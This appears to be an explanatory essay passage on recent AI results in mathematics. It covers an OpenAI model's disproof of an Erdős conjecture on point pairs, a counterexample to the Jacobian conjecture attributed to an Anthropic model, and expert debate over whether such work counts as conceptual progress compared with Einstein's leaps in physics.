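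Erdős thought that a regular grid was essentially the best arrangement for many points, and that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. He expected the number to fall below n raised to any power above 1, such as n^1.01, once n was large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* describes the solution as a more complicated arrangement in which the number of pairs grows faster.

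Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment, regards the disproof as real conceptual progress. According to 张, he thinks the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions and did not just search by brute force. He adds that the model was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, and that this was unlike Einstein's leap.

In remarks quoted by Stuff, a South African technology site, the mathematician Timothy Gowers likewise thought that many of the necessary ideas were already in print, and that an expert would have needed either no hint or only a suggestion to look them up. In the same month, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were mostly reusing techniques they had learned.

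Gowers and Castelvecchi made their judgments in May, and later results fit them less well. In July, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if a map defined by polynomials over the complex numbers can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. Mathematicians at first could not see why the construction worked. Shalyt and colleagues recount how mathematicians then took it apart, supplied a geometric explanation and generalised it.

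A proof can draw on known ideas and still contain new concepts. Riemann, for example, built his concept of curvature from existing mathematics. By this standard, an abstraction that makes a proof possible is a modest example of what Hassabis wants to see.

Physics requires two further steps. Erdős had stated his question precisely, and anyone can check whether a proof answers it. Einstein had to decide that physicists needed to explain why all bodies fall at the same rate, when most were content to measure the effect more accurately. He also had to connect his mathematics to the world, which he did through the principle of equivalence. A model working on a problem in pure mathematics never has to do this.
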